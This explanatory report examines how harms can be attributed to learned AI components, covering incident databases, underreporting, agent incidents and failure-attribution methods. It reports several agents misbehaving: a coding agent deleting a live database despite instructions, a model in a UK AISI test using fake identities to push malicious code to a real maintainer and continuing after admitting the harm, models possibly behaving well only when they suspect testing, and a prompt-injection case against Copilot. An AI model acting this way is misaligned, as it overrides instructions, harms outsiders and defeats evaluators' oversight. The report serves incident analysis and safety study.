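The question about visas covers the software, the reviewers and the government, while the question about flags covers only the software. An analyst who has chosen one of these questions doesn't need to decide whether the "real" cause was human or AI.

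The framework does not require analysts to isolate the learned component, and its worked examples don't always isolate it. For automated vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues estimated 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. They took the incidents from NHTSA's crash reports, which include crashes caused by other drivers. Part of the decrease may be due to the June 2025 amendment, after which companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

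Their chatbot example counts events closer to the software, namely conversations in which a US user sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. They estimated that these rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations seeking such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Because the chatbot's response is itself the risk event, nobody has to show that it led a particular user to self-harm.

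These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and the figures for bad responses came from tests on especially challenging conversations. The share of bad responses in ordinary conversations could be much lower.

Coders can disagree even when the question is precise. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model and three or four people check whether incidents matched parts of a question. The model's average kappa with people was 0.83 when judging whether chatbot incidents contained the specified risk event, close to the 0.87 between people. For automated vehicles, it was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. These averages could easily change because they come from so few raters and a single run of one model.

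The framework also lets analysts decline to answer. Mengesha and colleagues rated the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and in deepfake scams "unclassifiable". An analyst might have to give the ETS question about wrong flags the same rating, because answering it requires knowing which test-takers were honest.

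## How does underreporting distort the share of harm blamed on the learned part?

Coders can only classify harms that reach a database. Even if they label every incident correctly, the share blamed on learned components will be too low if harms from those components are less likely to reach it than other harms, and too high if they are more likely to.

A harm can get lost, or lose its explanation, at four points:

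- Nobody notices it.
- Somebody notices it but doesn't connect it with the system.
- Somebody connects it with the system but doesn't report it.
- Somebody reports it but leaves out the facts needed to find the cause.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel and point out that the biases at its stages multiply. If each of these four points let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 16 harms would be recorded with enough information to find the cause.

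### Harm that nobody notices

In the Kenyan clinics that used a language model for advice, some harmful recommendations made it into the final record of a visit. The clinicians presumably saw nothing wrong with them, and reviewers found the errors when they went through the visits afterwards. Nobody has shown that these recommendations injured a patient, but if one did, the clinic probably had no reason to report it.

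Few AI devices get a comparable check. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 could be linked to a registered prospective trial, and Lunde found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmission. The other devices may be safe, but if one of them slightly raised the death rate, probably no one would notice.

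Jiao and colleagues expect databases to undercount slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, because no single event prompts a report. AIAAIC's definition of an incident specifies a "sudden" event, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025).

### Harm that nobody connects with the system

Even a fatal crash can go unnoticed by the manufacturer. Ford learned of one in Philadelphia involving its BlueCruise system only when federal investigators contacted it a month later. If nobody had checked whether the driver assistance was on, the crash would probably have been recorded as ordinary driver error.

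Harm can be harder to connect to a device in medicine, where the patient was often already ill. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* notes that fatal cases are often complex, so doctors may struggle to tell whether a device caused the death. Deaths made up only 1.1% of manufacturers' MAUDE reports from 2005 to 2022. This could mean that devices rarely kill or that doctors usually attribute the deaths to illness. A sepsis patient whose risk a prediction program underestimated looks much like any other sepsis patient.

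People also hide their use of AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points to students and employees who use it without permission. If a chatbot's mistake ends up in an employee's report, the employer may notice the mistake and blame the employee, who has a good reason not to mention the chatbot.

### Harm that nobody reports

Philips had gathered thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. This is the clearest example of underreporting, though it comes from outside AI.

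Clinicians don't supply the missing reports. AHRQ PSNet's *Factors influencing the reporting of adverse medical device events* summarises an interview study in which most physicians who implant devices did not regularly report problems with them. In the Israeli study, about 0.5% of MAUDE reports came from health facilities and about 0.7% from voluntary reporters. Hospitals' own reporting systems also miss many harms. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry* cites a federal review of a 2008 sample, in which these systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients. That figure covers all kinds of harm, not only those from devices.

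Late reports cause the same problem temporarily. MedTech Dive describes a study of 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them, or about 600,000, after the 30-day deadline, including 9.1% that took more than 180 days. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a search of the database on any given day may miss a large part of one company's record. One product can change the share blamed on algorithms, as the mammography machine with 184 reports did.

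Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of 1,901 AI incidents, companies had reported fewer than 2% in their securities filings. This is weak evidence of concealment, though, because companies write those filings for investors and many incidents are too small to affect a share price.

### Reports without the facts

In November 2026 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published a study of summary reports, in which a device manufacturer describes several events at once. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, gives the main results:

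- 57% of the reports described a harm "without identified device or use problem".
- 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem.
- 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

The study covers medical devices in general, so it doesn't show whether reports on AI devices are better or worse. Babic and colleagues, however, found more missing fields in reports on AI devices.

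Some of the reports in the 57% are sound. A manufacturer can truthfully say that it found no problem if, for example, a patient suffers a known complication of an implant that worked as intended. The same wording would fit a miss that falls within a well-trained network's expected error rate.

Uncounted events can raise or lower the share of harm blamed on the learned part. Suppose one manufacturer puts 50 pump failures into one report labeled as a single event, while another files 50 separate reports of wrong predictions. A researcher would count one pump failure and 50 wrong predictions, even though there were 50 of each.

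KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that manufacturers had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone through a summary reporting programme whose reports the public could not see. The FDA defended the programme as a more efficient way to review events, but ended it in 2019. According to Kenner, the agency then let some companies continue summary reporting under exemptions that it never made public.

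Recent device reports have similar gaps. In data for June to October 2026 from openFDA, the agency's public data service, the code "Computer Software Problem" appears 10,231 times, again across all devices. The code for a harm with no identified problem appears 71,178 times, about seven times as often, and the code for insufficient information appears 17,327 times. The most common code, with 250,506 uses, is for incorrect or imprecise results, which either a bad sensor or a badly trained model could cause.

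A company that denies responsibility can keep outsiders from learning the cause. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* treats denial as a public relations tactic that also delays the information regulators and courts need to reduce the harm.

### Which AI harms reach the news?

The AIID, AIAAIC's repository and the OECD's monitor depend mostly on journalists. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, and that people don't submit all the covered incidents to the database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that people submit "a very small fraction" of the incidents the media report.

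Nobody has a good estimate of the total number of harms, but a rough one exists for one kind. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly to talk of suicide or self-harm in 4 million US conversations in 2025, but they found only 12 matching entries in the AIID. Because some entries describe many conversations, they also estimated that the 12 entries represent about 10,000 to 110,000 harms. That is at most 3% of the 4 million, and nearly all of it comes from two entries about general patterns. The gap in recorded injuries is probably smaller than this suggests, because many of the bad responses may have injured nobody.

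The trend in these entries is misleading too. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024, so the count rose sixfold in a year, while the estimated number of bad responses rose only 1.7-fold.

An automated news search can also overcount cases. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

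A small group of people decides much of what the AIID contains. By about May 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. When the editors asked contributors how they find incidents, most said they submit ones they happen to read about. Richards, Benn and Zilka found that its articles are almost all in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that, in 2024 data, three countries supplied 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC's repository. It also found that Tesla and Facebook had each deployed the system involved in about 6% of AIID incidents. Large companies may cause more harm because they have many users, but reporters also find them more interesting than an unknown firm with the same fault.

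Mengesha and colleagues describe what makes an incident likely to enter the databases. The databases will probably record an American chatbot's shocking answer if it spreads online and the company issues a public statement. They will probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

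Selecting incidents that make good stories probably raises the share of recorded harm blamed on learned components, because a chatbot that tells a user to die makes a better story than a programmer who typed 20% instead of 2%. In device reports, that share is probably too low, because a jammed scanner arm is much easier to notice than a wrong prediction.

The bias also changes over time. Atherton attributes part of the rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It describes underreporting as probably by far the larger effect, though it has no measurement to prove this. The OECD notes that coverage of AI incidents seems to be growing but has fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported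 by the media* (2026) sorted the incident coverage into 14 themes and found that some had grown as a share of the total while others had declined.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a group of products causes 1,000 harms in a year, and the learned component is a but-for cause of 200 of them, a true share of 20%. Wrong predictions are hard to spot, so people report only 5% of those 200 harms. They report 20% of the other 800, many of which involve visible breakdowns. The database then contains 10 reports of harm from learned components and 160 of other harm, so the recorded share is 10 of 170, or about 6%.

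Now suppose a newspaper investigation makes people suspicious of AI, and they start to report 40% of the harms from learned components. The recorded share rises to 80 of 240, or 33%. Researchers call this *stimulated reporting*, and *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists both it and underreporting among MAUDE's weaknesses.

Suppose manufacturers code half of the reported learned-component cases as user error. The number of reports stays the same, but the share blamed on the learned component halves.

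| | Blamed on the learned component | All reports | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm reported and coded correctly | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Low reporting | 10 | 170 | 6% |
| Low reporting, half miscoded | 5 | 170 | 3% |
| Publicity | 80 | 240 | 33% |
| Publicity, half miscoded | 40 | 240 | 17% |

The 17% is close to the truth only because two large errors happen to cancel out.

If coders make no mistakes, the distortion depends only on the ratio between the two reporting rates:

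recorded odds = true odds × (reporting rate for learned-component harms / reporting rate for other harms)

The odds are the number of learned-component harms divided by the number of other harms. In the low-reporting case, the true odds are 200/800, or 0.25. Multiplying by the ratio of the reporting rates, 5%/20%, gives 0.0625, which matches the reported odds of 10/160.

More reports therefore may not bring the recorded share closer to the true one. If a campaign doubled both reporting rates, the database would grow from 170 reports to 340, but the share would still be 6%. If it doubled only the reporting of other harms, the database would grow to 330 reports and the share would fall to 3%.

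The formula can also estimate the true share from the reported one. In the 2023 analysis of MAUDE, 25 of 266 reports (9%) described algorithm errors. This example assumes that all 25 were faults in learned components. If people report such faults half as often as other problems, the true share is 17%. If they report them a tenth as often, it is 51%. Nobody has measured how the reporting rates compare, so the 9% is compatible with either share.

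Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years. This holds only if reporting rates stay the same. In this model, a newspaper investigation between the two years would raise the share from 6% to 33% without any change in the products.

### Finding faults without waiting for reports

A modest random sample could give a more accurate estimate than a large collection of reports. If investigators picked 100 of the model's 1,000 harms at random and found the cause of each, their estimate would usually fall within about eight percentage points of the true 20%, whereas the 240 reports filed after the publicity give 33%. But to draw such a sample, investigators need to find unreported harms by going through patients' records, as the reviewers in Kenya did.

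An editorial in *The BMJ* calls for something similar on a larger scale. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), the editorial describes MAUDE as a useful addition to "active surveillance", in which researchers look for harm in data from routine care. These data include patients for whom nothing went wrong, so they supply the denominator. Santoro's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) warns that new laws on AI incident reporting will have problems without a denominator.

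*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes two kinds of check for AI medical devices. *Periodic revalidation* repeats the tests that the manufacturer used to get the device authorised, at increasingly long intervals if the results stay stable. In *performance monitoring*, hospitals collect wrong outputs and bad outcomes from actual use, partly through their electronic health records. Hospitals with the same device would pool summaries of their results in a registry, which would alert the FDA and the manufacturer to problems.

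Revalidation and performance monitoring provide different evidence about cause. Revalidation uses the same test data each time, so a worse result can't be due to a dirty sensor, a new group of patients or a careless user. It suggests the software is at fault, though not necessarily the learned part. But because the data stays the same, revalidation can't reveal that a device works badly on a hospital's new patients. Performance monitoring can, but it measures the whole system. If the registry shows that one hospital's results are much worse than the others', somebody still has to find out whether the cause is the model, the scanner or the staff.

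ECRI's work with the FDA, announced in November 2026, is a step towards this kind of monitoring. According to Health Data Management, the FDA has given ECRI a contract, but Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, gave no timetable or contract value and named no participating hospitals. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them, but it still relies on somebody noticing a problem.

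Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that a program has read, but the clinician may only glance at it. He wants hospitals to audit how often clinicians catch serious errors. The results would help with the miscoding in the model. If an audit found that most clinicians miss a certain kind of error, recording the next miss simply as user error would be misleading.

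The main objections to monitoring are its cost and the work it takes. Coleman and Pencina expect that hospitals won't adopt it widely if it is expensive or takes too much staff time, and that high costs would favour rich hospitals over poor ones. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, but it says that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency can't monitor AI on its own.

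To keep costs down, Coleman and Pencina would make their monitoring scheme voluntary and limit it to medium- and high-risk devices with unpredictable outputs. Both choices could bring back some of the bias that monitoring should remove. The hospitals that volunteer may have the best data and the most careful staff, so their results could look better than average. Coleman and Pencina call a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a fixed network that makes the same mistake every time would seem not to qualify, even if it misdiagnosed many patients.

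## What counts as the cause when an AI agent does harm?

An *AI agent* carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending emails or making purchases. Most current agents contain a language model that chooses each step. The code, prompts, tools, memory and permissions around the model make up the agent's *scaffold*.

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this among hundreds of public cases. The AI model could not have done this alone, though it is natural to say that the model deleted the database.

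### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step from the text it receives | An AI developer |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | The company that builds the agent |
| Memory | Carries notes from earlier work into later steps | The agent writes the notes, using the builder's software |
| Retrieved text | Brings in web pages, emails and files | Anyone, including an attacker |
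| Tools | Let the agent act, for example through a browser | The builder or another company |
| Permissions | Limit what the tools can reach or change | The user or the user's employer |
| Other agents | Share the work or check it | The builder or another company |
| Human approver | Accepts or refuses some actions | The user's organisation |

The model is the main learned component but often not the only one. A second model may check the output, or a trained filter may screen for dangerous requests.

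### Why "the model did it" leaves the question open

Write D for the model's decision to delete the database, P for its permission to do so, and N for the absence of anyone who had to approve the command. If H is the loss of the data, then

H = D and P and N

The same model with read-only access would have done no harm. A different model with the same access might have obeyed the instructions, and a person asked to approve the command would probably have refused. The model, its access and the lack of human approval all pass the but-for test, so it is as true to say that the permissions caused the harm as to say that the model did.

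Sometimes a harmful output follows a change to the model's instructions rather than to the model itself. In May 2025 the company xAI modified the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The learned component produced the words, but a hand-written instruction triggered them.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent may delete a database in one run and leave it alone in the next. So a single rerun can't show whether a factor caused the harm. Investigators need many reruns, with and without the factor, to see how much it changes the rate of harm.

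### Three classes of causal factor

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a framework for investigating such cases. It sorts possible causes into three classes and lists the data an investigator would need for each:

| Class | Possible causes | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold code | System prompts, logs from the scaffold, documentation, records of changes |
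| Contextual factors | An unclear task, faulty or excessive tools, bad or hostile information | User's instructions, text the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, and the other two classes help explain them. An agent adding payments to a website, for example, might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation) or fail to realise that subscribers must pay every month (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the code for handling errors (action). These labels describe behaviour and don't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

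They also don't show that the learned component was at fault. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffold cut off some error messages before they reached the model, even though this looks like an observation failure. Of the four kinds of system factor, only training data and learning methods concern how developers made the model, and even there the cause can be unclear. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial but may have done damage together.

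The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. This is a *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. An investigator can tell from public information that the scaffold failed to filter the email and that Copilot had access to the inbox. But the model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised the text as suspicious and complied anyway. Developers might fix these faults differently, and only the logs could help tell them apart.

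Companies hold those logs and may not keep them for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. The framework recommends keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer if somebody needs to investigate. It also recommends that developers preserve the exact version and settings of the system so that investigators can rerun the incident. Even complete logs may not show why a model acted, because its written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at the action.

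### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues looked for some of this information in 17 kinds of public source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records. They found 602 candidate reports. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

Every record in the registry needs a source and a supporting quotation. Each record also has fields for how the event began, how independently the agent acted, what it could do, which safeguards were in place and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Coders mark a field as unknown if the source doesn't give the answer. General databases such as the AIID and the OECD's monitor don't consistently require these details, although some of the AIID's optional taxonomies cover part of them.

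The field closest to the question of cause records the AI's role:

| Role of the AI | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on its output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

This separates cases that a general database might group together as harm from AI. But "the agent acted" refers to the whole agent, so it is a claim of system causation at most. The role was also debatable in 113 records. Depending on how a coder resolves those, the share of agent-acted records with real harm could range from 27% to 42%.

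These percentages don't measure how dangerous agents are, because researchers who find a weakness usually report it before anyone gets hurt. Such disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records but only five of the 184 with real harm. The same problem affects comparisons between agents. Among generative systems that acted, real harm appears in 8% of records on simple assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents, but this difference doesn't show that autonomy causes harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations, attacks and accidents, the share of records with real harm showed no clear trend across the four levels of autonomy (42%, 41%, 34% and 45%).

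In 87 of the registry's 184 records of real harm (47%), nobody had attacked or tricked the system. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, covers only prompt injection, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a database without being attacked.

The biggest gap in the registry is what the agent's tools could access. The public sources don't include this for any of the 487 records, so nobody can use the registry to check whether the same model with narrower permissions would have done less harm. Whether safeguards worked is unknown in 390 records. The labels also warrant caution because the second person who checked them could see the first person's choices, and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents.

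### An incident during a security test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran a challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

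AISI lists several contributing factors:

- The agent kept looking for a way to finish a hard task.
- In some runs, faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed.
- AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and nobody had set up monitoring designed for the test.
- Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

Internet access clearly passes the but-for test, because no model could have contacted the maintainer without it. The evidence that the faulty instructions were a cause is weaker, since in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended. The model probably mattered too, as 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 went wrong and only 3% of those with GPT-5.6 Sol, though these are small numbers.

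Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that people had lumped this incident together with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that involved different failures. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

Anthropic has classified similar behaviour in different ways. It studied four incidents in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, and found that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. According to Forkast, the company described one case disclosed in July as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software around the model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model doesn't act as its developers intended. But Anthropic said that the model in the AISI incident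 had shown "a severe form of dishonesty". Both descriptions can be right, because a badly configured test and a dishonest model can each be necessary for the same harm.

### Replaying the incident with something changed

AISI and Anthropic both reran parts of the worst case without real internet access. In AISI's reruns, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers started at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and edited its memory, a summary of its work so far. The original summary had misleadingly called real people "personas", so they replaced such wording in every rerun. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

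Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same run. Anthropic replayed the run from several points and, in some replays, edited the model's earlier reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the results.

| Investigator and starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, just before the malicious code | 16 additions about the maintainer | Attack continued in every replay |
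| AISI, same point | The same additions and an explicit ban on attacking | Attack continued in 3 of 25 replays |
| Anthropic, early in the run | None | Attack began in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Reasoning edited to mention possible harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | None | Model stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic, middle or late in the attack | Transcript edited to show that the developers were real | Model stopped in 5% |

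About four additions to the memory were usually enough for Mythos 5 to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it went on attacking when it resumed the task. This counts against the simplest excuse, that the model attacked only because it had too little evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in its answers supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated.

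The explicit ban had a much larger effect, so the lack of one was probably a but-for cause of the attack continuing from that point. But AISI tested the ban together with the 16 additions, so the result doesn't show that a ban would have been enough on its own. A ban normally appears in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where it might work better than in the agent's memory.

The two investigations got different results when they pointed out that real people could be harmed. Anthropic's early edit cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%, while AISI's additions had no effect. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's later edits hardly helped either, and the company suggests that the model builds up "momentum". But Anthropic's early edit also put the concern into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI added facts to a summary. Finding out which difference mattered would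 require making the same edit both early and late.

Investigators can also keep the situation the same and change the model. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 new simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 0.3% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and zero for its Opus 5.5, so by this comparison the learned component made a very large difference.

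However, the newer Anthropic models also showed more signs of suspecting that they were being tested for alignment. They may have behaved well for that reason, so the low rates don't prove that they would behave well in real use. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The replays also don't show why Mythos 5 behaves like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured reasoning that helps to complete tasks, but they lack the information about the training needed to test this. The investigators weren't outsiders, because Anthropic had supplied the model and AISI had supplied nearly everything around it. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, for an independent review.

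Which part is most to blame may not matter much for preventing harm. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Cutting off internet access is a reliable fix even if the model was the more surprising cause.

### A hijacked tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

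It is debatable whether that makes the tool a cause of the theft or just another weak point. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, and Segal saw the novelty in the victim having AI rather than the attacker having it.

The result of the but-for test depends on what the hackers would have done without the tool. If they had no other way in, the tool was a cause of the loss. If a group with months to prepare would have found another weak point, removing the tool might only have changed how they got in. Even then, the tool would be part of how this theft happened, and Binance would have good reason to secure it.

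A database entry that reads "AI tool hijacked" doesn't show whether the *learned component* was a cause. If the hackers only took over the tool's access, an ordinary program with the same permissions would have served them equally well. If they had to trick the model into doing something, the harm also depended on the model's failure to detect the trick.

### Harm from how agents work together

When a team of agents does harm, the cause may lie in how the team divides the work. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams can act less safely than a single agent in *Aligning AI Teams*. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

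Suppose one agent writes a program with a security flaw, a second tests it and a third delivers it to the customer. Either of the last two could catch the flaw, but each leaves that to the other. Each agent's conduct is then a but-for cause of any harm that results. But replacing the tester with another copy of the same model may help little, because the new copy, in the same position, might also leave the checking to someone else.

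Changing how the agents are arranged can work better. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. If such a change would have prevented a harm without changing any model, the arrangement was a cause of that harm. An incident form designed to identify which agent failed has no good place to record this kind of cause.

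Agents can also influence each other without belonging to a team. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and material for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these. The *trace* (step-by-step log) of a later run could show an agent picking up this material, but the decision to leave it there would be in an earlier run's trace.

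## Can the faulty step in an agent's run be found from its logs?

When an agent fails, its developers usually have a trace of the run and want to know which step to fix. Researchers call this problem *failure attribution*, and many have tried to solve it with language models. On one widely used benchmark, the most accurate methods now pick the same step as human experts in about half of cases. Researchers define the faulty step in at least two ways, and the meaning of such a score depends on the definition.

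### Two definitions of the faulty step

Suppose a shop uses agents to handle refunds. A customer returns a £400 camera and, under the current policy, should get £200 back. The run goes like this:

1. A search tool retrieves an old policy that allowed full refunds.
2. A language model overlooks the expiry date on the policy and drafts a refund of £400.
3. A checking agent approves the draft.
4. A payment agent, whose job includes querying unusual amounts, pays the £400 through a tool that has no limit.

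Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, blames the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Write τ for the recorded run and Ω for its outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let τ(t) be the same run with step t corrected. The steps before t stay as they were, and the steps after it adjust to the correction. The faulty step, t*, is then

t* = min { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(τ(t)) = 1 }

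where "min" picks the earliest step that meets the condition. If the search tool had returned the current policy, the model would presumably have drafted a refund of £200. Retrieval is therefore the faulty step. Correcting any of the other three would also have prevented the overpayment, but they come later.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They blame the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Let p(t) be the first t steps of the run, C(t) the set of all the ways it could continue from there, and c one of those continuations. Then

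t* = min { t : Ω(p(t) + c) = 0 for every c in C(t) }

After the retrieval, the model could still have detected the expiry date. After the draft, the checking agent could have rejected it, and after the approval, the payment agent could have queried the amount. The overpayment became inevitable only at the payment, so the payment is the faulty step. If the shop's system paid automatically after every approval, the faulty step would be the approval. Chen and colleagues chose this definition so that the fault is assigned to an agent meant to catch other agents' mistakes when it misses one.

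Neither definition covers the model that drafted the refund, although a correct draft would have prevented the loss. A label such as "retrieval" doesn't show whether a learned component was at fault. A trained model in the search tool may have ranked the wrong document first, or an employee may have forgotten to delete the old policy.

Either definition is hard to apply literally because a language model's output is partly random. Correcting a step might lead to success in only 70 of 100 reruns, and the first definition has no threshold for how many are enough. The second requires every possible continuation to fail, but a later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing the mistake, so people who label failures have to decide which continuations are realistic.

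### Dividing the blame

Investigators can divide the blame among several steps instead of picking one. Many researchers do this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint winnings among its players. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a 2025 paper on training teams of agents, describes Shapley's rule as the only fair way to divide such winnings.

Imagine starting with a faultless run and adding the faults one at a time, in random order. A fault's *Shapley value* is the probability that the harm first occurs when that fault is added. For fault i, the formula is

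φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of faults, S is any set of faults that doesn't include i, and |S| is its size. The value v(S) is 1 if the faults in S are enough to cause the harm, and 0 if they aren't. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the faults in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is 1 only when the faults in S aren't enough to cause the harm without i but are enough with it.

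In the refund run, all four faults were necessary for the overpayment, so it occurs only when the last one is added. Each fault is equally likely to be last, so each gets a quarter of the blame.

In the insulin program, a bad sensor and a faulty learned component were each enough to cause an overdose. Whichever fault comes first causes it, so each gets half the blame, although neither passes the but-for test. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents. If two agents are identical, removing either one changes nothing, because the other does the same work.

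Mixed cases are possible too. Suppose that the old policy and an arithmetic slip by the model would each have made the refund too large, but that the checking agent also had to miss the error:

| Structure of the harm | But-for causes | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| All four faults necessary | All four | 1/4 each |
| Either of two faults enough | Neither | 1/2 each |
| Missed check necessary, plus either the old policy or the slip | Missed check only | Missed check 2/3, old policy 1/6, slip 1/6 |

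The shares of blame depend on how the investigator lists the faults. At the payment step in the refund run, the agent didn't query the amount and the tool had no limit. If the investigator counts these lapses separately, there are five necessary faults with equal shares of the blame. The drafting model's share then falls from 25% to 20%, although its behaviour is the same.

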